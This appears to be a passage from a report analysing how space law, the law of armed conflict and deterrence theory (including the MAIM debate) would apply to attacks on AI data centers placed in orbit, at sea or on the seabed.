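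Space law ties private satellites closely to governments. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* warns that AI developers could exploit legal ambiguities to escape regulation in orbit, but there is less ambiguity about whose satellite an attacker has hit. Starmind's satellites would be under American jurisdiction, and Washington could not dismiss a rival's complaint about them as a private matter.

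Governments have also said they may treat attacks in orbit as attacks on themselves. The United States promised in its 2020 space policy to answer an attack on its space systems at a time and place of its choosing, which need not be in space. NATO declared in 2021 that an attack in space could trigger its mutual defense clause, with the allies deciding case by case. These statements were written mainly with military and other essential satellites in mind, so it is uncertain how they would apply to a few commercial data centers.

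Debris would draw other countries into the dispute. Article VII in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object "or its component parts" cause to another state. Fragments of a destroyed American satellite are still parts of an American object, so a country whose satellite they hit might first seek compensation from the United States. But a 1972 convention requires proof of fault for damage in orbit, which should shift the blame to the attacker.

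Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. The UN Charter gives this argument little support. Most lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack require the threat to be imminent, and a months-long training run would rarely meet that standard. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, which Israel had also called self-defense. The same objection would apply to a strike on a cluster at sea or in orbit.

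### When a data center becomes a military target

Once a war has begun, different rules govern what each side may attack, and they bind both sides regardless of who started it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how they apply to data centers. A data center is a lawful target only if its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The building itself has to serve the military, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. A data center that is training or running military AI would qualify, but one that has since switched to civilian work would not, even if an army now uses a model trained there.

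A commercial training run would therefore usually be protected, because a rival's fear that the model might become a weapon is too speculative to make the run a military target. A government project that openly sought military superiority would be a much clearer target. If there is real doubt about a data center's purpose, the attacker has to presume that it is civilian. That should help a cluster under water or in orbit if nobody can tell its purpose from outside.

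In practice, the protection may be weak. According to the Asia Society, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American companies "legitimate targets" for their suspected support of the US military, without showing what each site did. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called Iran's March strikes likely war crimes. Just Security was more cautious because there was no public evidence of what the buildings were running.

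Even if a data center is a lawful target, the attacker must weigh the expected military advantage against harm to civilians. Legal experts disagree about how to do this when the building serves both an army and civilians. The United States and Israel generally treat all of it as a target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would also count the damage to its civilian servers. Under either view, attacking an unstaffed seabed cluster used only for training, with no banks or hospitals relying on it, would cause little civilian harm. The cluster's remoteness would make a lawful attack easier to justify than one on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

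An attack on data centers in orbit may be harder to order, because debris could damage satellites used for weather forecasts or disaster relief. The same Starmind satellite might also process requests from an army and a student within minutes, so an attacker would struggle to show which satellites served the military.

Protecting a data ship with a naval escort could make the ship lawful to attack. The *San Remo Manual*, an influential but nonbinding guide to the law of naval warfare, lists sailing in a convoy with enemy warships among the things that can turn a merchant ship into a military target. In wartime, a navy may also capture an enemy's merchant ships, and a captured data ship could give it thousands of chips and perhaps a copy of the unfinished model.

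### Would a state give the order?

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%. The 60% for attacks covers everything from hacking upward, so the chance of a missile strike must be lower. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

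Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation could deter the attacker. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. They add that governments regard AI training as normal and bombing a data center as unacceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But it says either might take the risk if AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

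Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with strategic circumstances, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare sabotaging an AI project with American action against Iran's nuclear program. If the norm against such strikes weakens, it will probably weaken first for sites without people. A threat to start a nuclear war over an uncrewed steel vessel in international waters is hard to believe, so the threat of retaliation protects the vessel less than it protects a data center in Tennessee.

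Location probably matters most to a state that is worried but not desperate. A hundred technicians on site would not stop a government that expected to lose its independence, and a government that saw no danger would have no reason to attack even an empty barge. For states in between, a seabed cluster seems the easiest to attack, because a broken cable kills nobody and is weak evidence of an attack. Attacking a satellite in a large constellation would also kill nobody, but it would be harder to deny and would endanger other countries' satellites.

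Moving data centers to such places could also worry a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardened data centers could raise fears of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its AI project and refuses demands for transparency, its rivals could take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. SpaceX can explain its satellites by pointing to its customers, and HiCloud can point to cooling. A government caught hiding a training cluster on the seabed would have much more trouble giving an innocent explanation, because building there costs more and repairs are harder.
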